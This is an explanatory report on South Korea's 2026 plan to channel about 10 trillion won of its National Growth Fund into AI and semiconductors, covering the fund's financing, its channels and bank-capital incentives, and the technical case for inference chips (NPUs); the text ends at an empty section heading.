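# South Korea's plan to invest 10 trillion won in AI through the National Growth Fund in 2026

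## What South Korea announced in March 2026

The National Growth Fund is a South Korean programme that uses public and private money to finance advanced industries such as artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors, batteries and biotechnology. President Lee Jae Myung's government launched it in December 2025 and set its size at 150 trillion won over five years, about $102 billion at the time. On 17 March 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT and the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the financial regulator that runs the programme, said that the fund would put about 10 trillion won into AI and semiconductors during the year. *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*, a Yonhap news agency report carried by Associated Press of Pakistan, gives the sum as $6.7 billion. One purpose of the investment was to foster a Korean equivalent of Nvidia, the American company that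 sells most of the chips that AI runs on.

Those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed them to draw images, but developers now also use them to train AI models, which means fitting a model to large amounts of data, and to run the trained models, which is called inference. Inference happens every time somebody asks a chatbot a question. A neural processing unit (NPU) is a chip designed only for the calculations of neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"…K-팹리스, NPU 수출 지원 호소*, explains that a GPU handles training and inference broadly, whereas an NPU is tailored to particular AI calculations to save power and money. The Korean firms that design NPUs are, like Nvidia, fabless companies, which means they design chips and pay another firm, a foundry, to manufacture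 them.

### The meeting in Seoul

The ministry and the FSC presented the plan at the Press Center in central Seoul, at a joint meeting with the Korea Development Bank (KDB), the state-owned policy bank that manages the public half of the fund. The chief executives of five NPU designers attended: Rebellions, FuriosaAI, HyperAccel, DeepX and Mobilint. So the officials were speaking largely to companies that hoped to receive the money, and nobody there had much reason to question the plan.

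Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, said that GPUs lead the world market but are expensive and use enormous amounts of energy, and that large technology companies are competing to overcome those limits with NPUs specialised in inference. Bae said the ministry would therefore concentrate its support on Korean NPUs. Park Tae-wan, the ministry's director-general for ICT industry policy, added that buyers were moving from general-purpose chips to efficient ones, and that Korean designers needed large amounts of capital to turn their technology into a leading position abroad.

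Lee Eog-weon, the FSC's chairman, said the fund would supply 50 trillion won (about $33.5 billion) to the AI and semiconductor sectors over five years, including about 10 trillion in 2026. Lee argued that an AI business needs a large initial investment to build its infrastructure, new hardware at regular intervals, and more money as its market grows. Lee therefore promised "patient" capital, which comes from investors who can wait many years for a return. The FSC also outlined separate investment strategies for building, operating and maintaining AI infrastructure.

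KDB chairman Park Sang-jin said the bank had invested in Korean AI chip companies early on and again later. It would now do so more boldly, with the fund as one of several instruments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Foster 'K-NVIDIA'*. He spoke of supporting the whole chain from fabless firms through foundries to packaging, the step in which a manufacturer encloses a finished chip and connects it to the rest of a system. The five chief executives presented their plans for next-generation low-power NPUs. They told the officials that they had limited time to enter foreign markets and needed large investments to do so, Digital Today reported. Neither newspaper gave a sum for any of the five companies.

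### Two tracks

Bae presented the announcement as part of a larger aim to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. In remarks that appear in Asia Business Daily's *Two-Track Strategy* (2026), the minister described a "two-track" strategy for achieving this, in which the country would acquire GPUs on a large scale while building up a domestic market for NPUs.

The first track rests on an agreement with Nvidia. On 31 October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that the Korean government and Korean companies would add more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The government's share was a little over 50,000, for a planned National AI Computing Centre and for the cloud providers NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud. Samsung Electronics planned to install another 50,000 or more in its own "AI factory". The state was therefore a minority buyer in a deal that officials often present as a national one.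 Bae told the March meeting that Korea had "introduced" the 260,000 GPUs the year before, but he was most plausibly referring to the agreement. Jeon (2026) reported in *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Gyeong-hun Meets Jensen Huang* that in June 2026 Bae was still promising to finish introducing the chips within the year.

The second track developed from a strategy for the AI chip industry that the science ministry published in December 2025. In the short term, the ministry wanted to bring cheap, low-power NPUs to the inference market. In the longer term, it wanted Korean firms to be able to lead in AI chips generally. The strategy included a project to support the design and production of Korean AI chips. The ministry called this the K-Nvidia project and proposed it to the FSC as a candidate for the new fund.

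The FSC accepted it. On 19 December 2025 Lee Eog-weon reported to the president that the regulator had chosen seven "megaprojects", large undertakings that would have first call on the fund's attention. Asia Business Daily's *First Investment of 150 Trillion Won National Growth Fund Targets Seven Projects* lists them:

- the K-Nvidia project
- the National AI Computing Centre
- a foundry for advanced AI chips in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul
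- energy infrastructure for the semiconductor cluster in Yongin
- a plant for power semiconductors, which control electric current, in North Chungcheong province
- a factory for solid-state battery materials in Ulsan
- an offshore wind farm in South Jeolla province

Yonhap's account of the same briefing, in Lokmat Times' *S. Korea to funnel public growth fund into AI, semiconductors* (2025), also mentions large clusters of Nvidia GPUs. The fund was therefore to help pay for data centres full of Nvidia's products as well as efforts to develop a Korean competitor to Nvidia. These aims are compatible if Korean companies need computing power before Korean chips can supply it, which is roughly what Bae argued. Because the fund covers both, a large total for "AI" is a poor guide to how much support Korean chip designers will get.

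### What the 10 trillion won contains

Yonhap's report opens with 10 trillion won for "the artificial intelligence (AI) sector", but later quotes Lee as saying "the AI and semiconductor sectors". The difference amounts to several trillion won. The fund's management plan for 2026, which the FSC and other ministries announced on 16 December 2025, set aside 6 trillion won (about $4.1 billion) for AI and 4.2 trillion won (about $2.8 billion) for semiconductors (Asia Business Daily, 2025), or 10.2 trillion won in total.

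Lee's five-year figure of 50 trillion won also covers both AI and semiconductors. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't, private sector launch joint $102 billion fund* (2025) gives 30 trillion won for AI and 20.9 trillion for semiconductors, a total of 50.9 trillion.

| Sector | Five years (trillion won) | 2026 (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 30 | 6 |
| Semiconductors | 20.9 | 4.2 |
| *AI and semiconductors together* | *50.9* | *10.2* |
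| Mobility | 15.4 | 3.1 |
| Biotechnology and vaccines | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| *Whole fund* | *150* | *30* |

Lee did not break down the totals in the remarks newspapers reported, so this reading is an inference from the arithmetic. It is fairly safe, because both totals match to within about 2 percent and the Financial Services Commission's English notice of the meeting, *FSC and MSIT hold joint conference on promoting AI semiconductor industry* (2026), also assigns the 50 trillion won to AI and semiconductors jointly. The notice does not mention the 10 trillion won.

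The March announcement contained no new money. The government had already published the same amounts in December and repeated them on 9 January in its economic strategy for the year, which Asia Business Daily's *30 Trillion Won National Growth Fund to Focus on AI, Semiconductors* (2026) summarises. In March, the ministry and the FSC added together two lines of an existing plan and attached the total to the K-Nvidia project.

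The 10 trillion won appears to be one year's share of a five-year allocation, since every figure in the table's right-hand column is one fifth of the figure beside it, after rounding. If planners had added up the cost of projects that were ready for finance, the split would probably have been less even, because a chip plant and a vaccine laboratory need money on different schedules. The fund could miss or exceed the 10 trillion won target without a change of plan. By the time of the launch, companies, ministries and local governments had submitted more than 100 proposals worth 153 trillion won, and the FSC said it would keep approving investments in 2026 even if demand exceeded the 30 trillion won planned for the whole fund. Through November the fund supplied over 8 trillion won to AI-related firms, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related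 sectors* (2026). By then, a stronger won had raised the dollar value of 10 trillion won to $7.55 billion.

The semiconductor part is also broader than the event suggested. The government's January strategy ties the 4.2 trillion won to the goal of making South Korea one of the world's top two semiconductor powers. The country already dominates memory chips, and the money is meant to extend that strength to system semiconductors (chips that process data rather than store it), packaging, materials, components and manufacturing equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *4.2 Trillion Won Invested in K-Semiconductor National Growth Fund* (2026). NPUs are system semiconductors, so their designers qualify, but they share the allocation with specialty gas suppliers and companies building factories. The five firms at the Press Center could expect some fraction of the 10 trillion won, but officials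 did not say how much.

The figure of 50 trillion won also has other meanings in FSC documents. In April 2026 the regulator announced "KRW50 trillion-plus" of investment in high-tech industry. The Financial Services Commission's *High-tech Industry Investment Worth KRW50 Trillion-plus Planned for Five Years* (2026) divides that sum into 15 trillion won for buying shares in companies directly and 35 trillion for privately managed investment funds, covering every sector. The original plan also had 50 trillion won for infrastructure and another 50 trillion for low-interest loans. These amounts divide the fund by method, whereas Lee's 50 trillion divides it by industry, so a loan to a chip maker would count towards both. All of them belong to the original fund of 150 trillion won, which the government decided in July 2026 to enlarge to 200 trillion, as 박 and 김 (2026) reported in *국민성장펀드 50조 늘려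 200조… 우주항공 등 미래전략산업도 지원*.

### Shares and loans instead of grants

Reports of the announcement used the word "invest" for the whole sum, and an English-speaking reader could easily take 10 trillion won for a budget that the government meant to spend. The fund does not work by giving money away. For 2026 the plan divided its 30 trillion won among four methods:

- 3 trillion won for direct investment, in which the fund buys new shares in a company or takes a stake in the expansion of a factory
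- 7 trillion won for indirect investment, in which it puts money into investment funds alongside banks and pension funds
- 10 trillion won for infrastructure, such as data centres, power supply and industrial sites
- 10 trillion won for loans at 2 to 3 percent interest, close to what the government itself pays to borrow, for large facilities and for research and development

In each case the fund receives shares, a stake in an asset or a claim to repayment. The original plan also counted on private investors for half of the 150 trillion won, and Lee spoke in March of linking the fund with private capital.

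The plan gave no such breakdown for AI and semiconductors alone, so the split of the 10 trillion won between equity and debt cannot be determined. The split matters to recipients because a manufacturer with a factory and steady sales can carry a loan of several trillion won and benefits considerably from a low interest rate, while a young chip designer with small revenues and no factory to pledge as collateral needs investors to buy its shares. Direct share purchases were the smallest of the four channels, at a tenth of the year's total.

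When the Financial Services Commission (FSC) introduced the programme in *Government Plans to Set Up National Growth Fund Worth KRW150 Trillion* (2025), it said it would supply more of the money as investment than as credit. The plan for 2026 does so on paper, with 20 trillion won of investment and 10 trillion of loans, although half of the investment is in infrastructure. Kim Sang-bong, an economics professor at Hansung University, told Korea JoongAng Daily at the fund's launch that if the government mostly expanded lending, financially weak smaller firms might just replace their existing debts with cheaper ones. Kim wanted stricter standards for choosing companies and more direct investment.

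## How the National Growth Fund raises and places its money

The government can borrow the public half of the money instead of taking it from the budget, because companies must repay the fund's loans and the fund can eventually sell the shares it buys. KDB borrows the money by selling bonds, and the state guarantees that buyers will be repaid with interest. The proceeds go into the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund, a separate fund within the bank, which lends to companies and projects, buys shares, or puts money into privately managed investment funds. Banks, pension funds, companies and individuals then add their own money.

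The government set the public and private halves of the fund at 75 trillion won each, about $51 billion when the programme opened in December 2025. The public half is more certain because the state can raise it as long as the National Assembly keeps approving the guarantees. The private half depends on what investors think of each project, and the Financial Services Commission described their participation as voluntary when it presented the plan. Officials nevertheless called the private 75 trillion won a minimum, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

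### The law and the guarantee

The fund's design grew out of a smaller programme of low-interest loans for semiconductor companies, which the government introduced through KDB in 2024 and which was worth 17 trillion won over three years. Kim Ki-tae, an FSC official who helped design both programmes, recalled in The Asia Business Daily's *From Low-Interest Semiconductor Loans to a 150 Trillion Won Fund* that some people had wanted direct subsidies, but the state of public finances ruled out large ones. Kim argued that the loans proved more effective because they cut companies' financing costs considerably for little government spending.

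On 27 August 2025 the National Assembly amended the Korea Development Bank Act to create the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund. The planned size was then 50 trillion won, judging by the headline of The Asia Business Daily's *50 Trillion Won Advanced Industry Fund to Be Established*, and the government announced 75 trillion two weeks later. The amendment also raised KDB's authorised capital, the most that the government may put into the bank, from 30 trillion to 45 trillion won. MLex's *South Korea approves plan to sharply raise financial support for AI sector* (2025) describes both changes as ways to expand support for AI and other strategic industries. The government promulgated the law on 9 September, and the fund opened three months later.

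KDB also contributes enough money to cover the interest on the bonds. Without this money, the fund would have trouble buying shares in young companies, which may pay no dividends for years while bondholders expect interest on schedule.

To obtain the guarantee, KDB estimates how many bonds it will have to sell in the coming year, gets the FSC's opinion, and applies to the Ministry of Finance and Economy. The cabinet and the National Assembly must also agree, so parliament controls how much the fund may borrow. *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도* (류, 2026) describes this procedure for the 2027 bonds, which can run for up to 19 years. Two committees decide who receives the money. An investment review committee of industry experts, financial specialists and KDB officials first assesses each proposal. A fund management committee then makes the final decision on any project that uses money from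 the public half.

The fund also has a strategy committee, whose chairs include well-known business figures, but it only gives advice, as the Financial Services Commission's *National Growth Fund Launched to Propel Reinvigoration of Korean Economy* (2025) explains. In July 2026 the commission said it would add two more committees in September, one to manage risk and one to follow up on investments. According to 박 and 김, the aim was to make decisions as objective and transparent as those of the National Pension Service, the country's public pension fund.

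### Who takes the first losses

The state guarantee protects buyers of KDB's bonds, but not a commercial bank that buys shares in a chip company alongside the fund. To attract such a bank, the government can take a first-loss, or subordinated, position, in which its stake absorbs losses before other investors' stakes do.

The management plan for 2026 allowed the state to take a first-loss position of up to 40 percent in funds that invest in technology companies for more than ten years, and up to 20 percent in the fund sold to the public. If the state holds a 40 percent first-loss position in a fund of 100 billion won and the fund's companies lose 30 billion won of their value, the state bears the whole loss. If they lose 60 billion, the state loses its entire 40 billion and the other investors share the remaining 20 billion.

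The government budgeted 1 trillion won (about $680 million) for first-loss positions in 2026. That is about 3 percent of the 30 trillion won planned for the year, too little to give the whole programme much protection. Even if it had backed only share purchases, direct and indirect, it would have covered just the first 10 percent of losses. Officials therefore have to choose which investors to protect. The Financial Services Commission said in April 2026 that the public money would take a subordinated position in direct investments that were especially risky or needed especially patient capital.

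The rest of the public half has no such label, but taxpayers back it too. If many investments failed, the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund would own less than it owed, and the state would have to pay the bondholders if KDB could not. Taxpayers could therefore end up paying for a bad 2026 investment many years later, even though no one had voted for a subsidy.

### Four channels

The fund's four channels differ in what a recipient gives up and in who suffers if a project fails.

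| Channel | Five years (trillion won) | 2026 (trillion won) | What the recipient gives | Who loses if the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct investment | 15 | 3 | New shares | The shareholders, including the fund |
| Indirect investment | 35 | 7 | New shares, which go to a privately managed fund | First-loss investors in that fund, then the others |
| Infrastructure finance | 50 | 10 | A stake in the project or repayment from its income | Owners and subordinated investors, then senior lenders |
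| Low-interest loans | 50 | 10 | Repayment with interest of 2 to 3 percent | The borrower's owners, then the lenders |

In August 2026, the fund agreed to invest 150 billion won (a little over $100 million) directly in Wonik Robotics, which wanted to raise 350 billion won for a robot-hand factory and an AI centre. It left the other 200 billion to private investors, according to *국민성장펀드, 원익로보틱스 1500억 지분투자…피지컬AI 키운다* (도, 2026). The fund was to receive convertible preferred shares, and other companies may have to accept similar terms. Holders of preferred shares normally come before ordinary shareholders when a company pays dividends or closes down, and the right to convert lets them exchange these for ordinary shares if the company does well. If Wonik Robotics failed, its ordinary shareholders would lose their money first, but the fund might still recover very little because a failed company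 has to pay its lenders before any shareholder.

In the indirect channel, the fund committee selects private managers and leaves individual investments to them, according to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 정책성펀드, 7.2조 규모로 조기 결성* (2026). The 7 trillion won for 2026 had three parts: 5.6 trillion for investment funds with institutional investors, 0.8 trillion for the ten-year technology funds and 0.6 trillion for the fund sold to the public. The plan assigned 70 percent of the largest part to blind funds, whose investors commit money before they know which companies will receive it, and 30 percent to project funds, which raise money for a particular deal.

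The blind funds had raised 7.18 trillion won (about $5.4 billion) by the end of November, well above the year's target of 3.8 trillion, according to *국민성장펀드 블라인드펀드 7.2조 조기 결성...투자 본격 개시* (김, 2026). Most of that money had not yet reached companies, because the fund managers were only starting to invest in earnest.

Infrastructure projects usually have a special purpose company, which owns a single asset such as a power plant or a data centre and pays its investors from that asset's income. Investors can choose how much risk to take. Senior lenders are paid first, while subordinated investors are paid after them and normally expect a higher return. Early applications included a floating solar plant for the National AI Computing Centre and a scheme to reuse waste water from the chip factories in Pyeongtaek.

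The fund also makes low-interest loans, at 2 to 3 percent. In August 2026 it approved a ten-year loan of 560 billion won for Doosan Tesna, a company that tests semiconductors, and a seven-year loan of 300 billion won for an LG Energy Solution battery plant. Where demand is high, private banks can join through a syndicated loan, in which several lenders finance one borrower. A lender earns only the agreed interest, however well the new plant does, and these rates leave the fund almost no margin to cover defaults. The loans therefore suit borrowers that are very likely to repay.

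### How the government draws in banks

Banks are the obvious source of the private 75 trillion won, but regulation makes it expensive for them to own shares in young companies. A bank must finance part of its assets with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not immediately threaten depositors. Regulators multiply the value of each asset by a risk weight for its type and require capital in proportion to the result. The Basel rules, the international standard for banks, set the minimum at 8 percent of this risk-weighted value.

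Under the old Korean rule, shares in unlisted technology companies that a bank held through a fund generally carried a risk weight of 400 percent. The weight is 100 percent for an investment that qualifies as part of a government policy programme.

| Risk weight | Weighted value (billion won) | Capital at 8 percent (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 percent | 400 | 32 |
| 250 percent | 250 | 20 |
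| 100 percent | 100 | 8 |

The cut frees 24 billion won of capital, which the bank can use to support other business. If shareholders want a 10 percent return on their capital, the investment has to earn 3.2 billion won a year at the old weight and 0.8 billion at the new one. In practice, banks hold more capital than the minimum, which raises all the figures in the right-hand column by the same proportion.

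The table's middle row matters because the FSC also changed the general rule. From 2026, most shares that banks hold for the long term carry a risk weight of 250 percent, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Inaugural Meeting on Transforming Financial Industry for Productive Finance* (2025). The regulator kept the 400 percent weight for venture capital and for holdings of less than three years. The Asia Business Daily's *Easing of Bank RW Regulations* describes that exception more narrowly, as venture shares that a bank holds for short-term trading or that have volatile prices. For a long-term investment outside the exception, joining the National Growth Fund lowers the weight from 250 to 100 percent, a considerably smaller reduction than the one officials usually quote.

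The 100 percent weight also predates 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *76 Trillion Support for Advanced Industries and SMEs*, an article about an earlier support package, reports that the rules already allowed it, but banks found it hard to tell whether an investment qualified and seldom used it. The FSC therefore published criteria. The investment must belong to a policy fund that supports a specific part of the economy, the state or a policy bank must provide "a certain level" of subsidy or investment, and public authorities must supervise and restrict what the fund does.

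In March 2026 the regulator made these criteria easier to apply. A government programme can qualify on the basis of a policy announcement, without a law of its own. *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026), a newsletter from the Seoul law firm 법무법인 세종, explains that state support can be direct investment or cover for losses, and that the lower weight also applies to a bank that invests through a fund.

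A low risk weight makes sense if public money would absorb much of the loss. If the state's first-loss position is thin, the bank is nearly as likely as before to lose its 100 billion won, but has a quarter of the capital to absorb the loss. The FSC's published summary gives no minimum for the "certain level" of support, so it is difficult to judge how well the capital rule matches the risk.

Insurers received a similar concession in April 2026. The FSC said it would lower the rate at which they must set aside capital for unlisted shares from 49 percent to 20 percent or less for policy programmes such as the National Growth Fund. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Eases Bank and Insurance Capital Regulations Significantly* reports that, to qualify, an insurer must plan to invest for more than ten years. Insurers may be better long-term partners for the fund than banks, since many of their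 obligations fall due decades from now.

The other obstacle is fear of punishment, because Korean supervisors can inspect a bank after an investment fails and sanction those responsible. A manager therefore takes less personal risk by lending against an apartment than by backing a chip designer. On 6 March 2026, an FSC committee exempted financial institutions that take part in the National Growth Fund from sanctions for losses, unless they acted with intent or gross negligence. Financial News' *Liability Exemptions Granted to Financial Firms* (2026) reports that the exemption covers all four channels, including when a bank buys new shares in a company alongside the fund or joins one of the fund's low-interest loans.

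On 7 December the FSC extended this protection to other government-led investment funds and to loans for start-ups in new industries. The general rules already said that supervisors should not punish honest losses, as 헤럴드경제's *정책성 펀드 통한 투·융자 업무도 국민성장펀드 준해 면책* (2026) points out. But a person in the industry told the newspaper that financial firms need an explicit exemption to defend themselves in an inspection. The FSC also wants a committee at each bank to decide whether an employee's request for exemption should go forward. At present the head of the bank's audit department decides alone.

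### Does the design cure the faults of earlier funds?

In two earlier state-backed investment programmes, the New Deal Funds and the Innovation Growth Funds, the South Korean government and KDB supplied seed money, while private managers raised the rest and chose the companies. Kim Ki-tae argues that officials had little influence over where the money went once they had appointed a manager. In Kim's view, managers cared most about returns and getting their money out, so investments became smaller and shorter. The average investment was 5 to 6 billion won, or about $4 million, which Kim considered far too little for projects that could reshape an industry.

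Direct investment is the most convincing answer to this complaint. The fund's own committee decided to invest 150 billion won in Wonik Robotics, at least 25 times the old average. In March 2026, the government also relaxed the funding limits for megaprojects by companies such as Samsung Electronics and SK hynix. 류 (2026), in *150조 국민성장펀드, D램 등 '메가 프로젝트' 한도 빗장 풀었다*, described the support available to them afterwards as practically unlimited.

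But private managers still pick the companies in the indirect channel, which is more than twice as large as the direct one, and Kim blamed this arrangement. The management plan for 2026 also brought the Innovation Growth Fund, one of the programmes Kim criticised, into the National Growth Fund. To address the problem, the FSC says it will favour managers who raise the value of the companies they invest in over those who promise quick returns. The ten-year technology funds deal with impatience more directly, but they made up only 0.8 trillion of the 7 trillion won planned for the channel in 2026.

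The financial terms for managers could still encourage caution, which was part of the old problem. *국민성장펀드 수익률 높인다···운용사 성과보수 최대 20% 확대* (박, 2026) reported in June that managers would have to put in subordinated money of their own and could earn performance fees of up to 20 percent. These terms came with plans for a second fund of 600 billion won and may not apply to the whole channel. Managers would have good reason to be careful because they would lose money before the other investors do. Performance fees do less harm in a ten-year fund because a profit in the ninth year counts as much as one in the second.

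It is too early to know whether the typical indirect investment will be larger than before, but the blind funds are now big enough to make large investments. In *국민성장펀드에 7.2조원 뭉칫돈···첨단산업 모험자본 공급 본격화*, 박 (2026) counted 17 of them, which gives an average size of about 420 billion won.

In April 2026, the FSC identified a weakness in direct investment. KDB and the big financial groups find most of the candidates, and they pay more attention to a company's finances than to its technology, so they could easily overlook a chip designer with an excellent product and years of losses. The FSC's solution was a joint body in which venture capital firms, private equity firms and ministries would suggest companies. The new design allows larger investments than the old funds made, but its ability to find the right companies is unproven.

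At the launch, before the programme had lent anything, the economist Kim Sang-bong warned that weak smaller firms might use cheap loans to refinance old debts. The August 2026 loans to Doosan Tesna and LG Energy Solution were for specific factories, not for paying off existing loans. Doosan Tesna's loan covers about two thirds of the cost of its new and enlarged plants, and LG Energy Solution's covers about four fifths of its investment in Cheongju.

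A milder worry remains that the public money only lowered LG Energy Solution's interest bill. The company might have built the same plant with an ordinary bank loan, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it would have. Kim Sang-bong's original concern also becomes more relevant as the fund turns to smaller borrowers, for whom the FSC promised more low-interest lending in April.

### Approval, payment and a larger fund

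When officials report how much the fund has supplied, they generally mean the amount the committee has approved for projects. Companies receive the money as they need it, which can take years for a factory and longer for a blind fund, whose manager must first find companies to invest in.

KDB's estimates for 2027 give a rough idea of how far payments lag behind approvals. The bank expects to need up to 18 trillion won of new bonds (about $12.5 billion at the exchange rate of late July 2026), of which 13.5 trillion is for payments during 2027 to projects that the fund approves in 2026 and 2027. The targets for those two years total 70 trillion won. If the public half supplies 35 trillion of that, the 2027 payments will cover less than two fifths of the public share. The comparison is rough because the fund will also have made some payments in 2026, but much of the money will arrive in 2028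 or later. The government can therefore fully meet its 2026 target of 10 trillion won for AI and semiconductors while many of the companies are still waiting for the cash. A person in the financial industry told 류 that the speed at which approvals turn into corporate investment matters more than their size.

Of the remaining bonds, 2.8 trillion won will refinance earlier ones and 1.6 trillion won will provide a cash reserve. The fund has existed only since December 2025, so bonds that need replacing in 2027 presumably had terms of two years or less. If so, the fund is lending for seven or ten years with money that it partly borrows for two or less, and a rise in interest rates would increase the cost of funding its existing loans.

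The approved totals also count private money inconsistently. In November 2026 the committee approved 2.2 trillion won for a Hyundai data centre. *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026) shows that almost 1 trillion of it comes from Hyundai's own companies and private lenders. For Wonik Robotics, the August total includes the fund's 150 billion won but not the 200 billion from private investors. Adding up approvals from different months therefore does not reliably measure public support.

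The July 2026 decision to enlarge the fund to 200 trillion won (about $139 billion) came before the fund had paid out most of the money it had approved. The yearly volume is to rise from 30 trillion to 40 trillion won, and the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Plans to Accelerate Structural Reforms in Finance* (2026) cites growing demand and tougher international competition as the reasons. Direct investment is to grow from 3 trillion to 5 trillion won a year, raising its share of the total from 10 to 12.5 percent, a modest move in the direction critics of the loans had asked for. The commission also plans a new investment company, provisionally called Korea Strategic Technology Partners, to manage up to 10 trillion won of the fund's very long-term money.

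The enlarged programme is separate from a 20 trillion won ($13.9 billion) strategic fund that the government wants to open in 2027 at the Korea Investment Corporation, which has so far invested part of the country's foreign reserves abroad. The strategic fund would start with shares the state already owns instead of borrowed money, and it would have no end date. It still needed a change in the law when Lee (2026) reported the plan in *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries*.

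The money set aside to absorb first losses is not growing with the National Growth Fund. The 2027 budget plan again provides about 1 trillion won of policy money, according to 이데일리's *국민성장펀드 연 40조로 확대…미래산업에 돈줄 튼다* (2026). That would be 2.5 percent of the year's volume, down from just over 3 percent. Private investors will have to accept a little more risk, or the government will have to protect fewer of them. 이데일리's *내년 40조 푸는 국민성장펀드…투자처·수익성 확보 비상* (2026) reported that by late November, calls were growing for the government to settle the fund's investment principles before expanding it.

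## Why the plan favours chips built for inference

The government's case for financing Korean NPUs rests on four claims: demand for inference is growing, GPUs are expensive and use a lot of power when running it, specialised chips can do it for less, and Korean companies can design and sell such chips. There is good evidence that demand is growing and that GPUs leave most of their arithmetic units idle when they generate text for a few users. The savings from specialised chips depend heavily on how customers use them, and there is little independent evidence about Korean chips.

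The science ministry made this case in its AI chip strategy, which the government adopted on 18 December 2025, according to Yoo's *South Korea outlines plans to advance AI-biotechnology, AI-chip sectors* (2025). The ministry planned large testbeds for evaluating Korean NPUs, so that companies could eventually sell the chips packaged with Korean AI models. To create customers, it also planned seven public-sector projects, including computing for government offices and AI analysis of CCTV footage, as well as trials in cars, home appliances, robots and defence equipment, according to Financial News' *Government Launches Pan-Ministerial Task Force to Address Coupang Incident* (2025). A policy fund separate from the National Growth Fund would also provide over 300 billion won (about $200 million) to start-ups by 2030.

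The trade ministry's own chip strategy, published eight days earlier, also directed research money towards inference. MLex's *South Korea unveils strategies to strengthen AI chip sectors* (2025) names chips for devices and processing-in-memory chips, which do some calculation inside the memory.

### How fast demand is growing

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) cites projections that annual sales of inference chips will grow four- to sixfold over the next five to eight years, or 19 to 43 percent a year. Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, also point out that newer models need more inference for each question. Reasoning models, for example, write a long sequence of intermediate steps before they answer.

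GPUs also do inference, so growth in inference need not benefit specialised chips. Financial News' *[Editorial] To Nurture a Korean Nvidia, Strengthen Semiconductor Fundamentals First* (2025) cites forecasts by the research firm Gartner that the GPU market will grow from $70 billion in 2025 to $180 billion in 2030, and the market for application-specific chips, which include NPUs, from $21 billion to $70 billion. The specialised market would grow faster, but the GPU market would still be more than two and a half times as large. Part of the specialised market is also closed to Korean designers, because companies such as Google design chips for their own data centres.

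GPUs are expensive. In 2025 the government spent 1.46 trillion won on a batch of 10,000 GPUs according to the editorial, or about 13,000 according to the ministry. That is 112 to 146 million won ($76,000 to $99,000) per GPU, presumably including the servers.

### Why generating text leaves a GPU idle

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a user sends a question, the chip first processes all its tokens together, in a phase called prefill, so it can reuse each weight it fetches from memory many times. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In this phase, called decoding, the chip has to read the weights again for every token and performs only about two operations for each byte it reads, according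 to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026). *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, a Chinese model, needs roughly 100 times as much memory traffic per calculation in decoding as in prefill.

The speed of the memory therefore sets a limit that faster arithmetic cannot raise. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and one byte for each, which makes 70 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 GPU can read 4.8 terabytes, or 4,800 gigabytes, a second. If it reads every weight once per token, then for one user:

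tokens per second ≤ 4,800 ÷ 70 ≈ 69

Most of the chip is idle in the meantime. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the H100, the H200's predecessor, at 1,979 trillion operations a second and 3.35 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. It can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, but decoding for one user needs only two per byte. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains that the idle units still draw power. Bae Kyung-hoon's complaint about the energy use of GPUs therefore has a sound technical basis.

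Real chips do not reach the memory limit either. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured one-user decoding with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs. The small L4 used about 81 percent of its memory bandwidth, and the H100 only 27 percent. The H100's memory is rated eleven times as fast as the L4's but delivered less than four times as much data, which makes the H100 poor value for serving a single user.

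Data centres usually serve many users at once, however. A chip can read the weights once and use them to produce the next token for every user, which engineers call batching. Each user still adds some memory traffic, because the chip must also read a cache of intermediate results for each conversation. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that batching does not reduce this traffic. If each cache takes one gigabyte, the chip must read 102 gigabytes to produce one token for each of 32 users, compared with 70 for the weights alone. Each user then gets at most 47 tokens a second instead of 69, but the chip produces about 1,500 in total.

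A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. If it activates 10 billion of its 70 billion parameters per token, one user could get up to 480 tokens a second. But different users' tokens need different experts. If each token used a random seventh of the weights, 32 tokens would together need over 99 percent of them.

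| Parameters used per token | Users | Data read per step (GB) | Most tokens per second, each user | Most tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 billion | 1 | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| All 70 billion | 32 | 102 | 47 | about 1,500 |
| 10 billion of 70 billion | 1 | 10 | 480 | 480 |
| 10 billion of 70 billion | 32 | about 102 | about 47 | about 1,500 |

The rows for one user leave out the cache. Including it would lower 69 to 68 and 480 to 436. In every row, the chip still needs enough memory to hold all 70 gigabytes of weights.

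Batching thus weakens the argument against GPUs considerably, since it cuts the chip time per token by a factor of more than 20, but it does not remove the argument. An H100 would need around 300 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy on the weights, and those users' caches would not fit in its memory. Operators also have to put fewer users on each chip when customers want very fast answers.

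### What an NPU removes and adds

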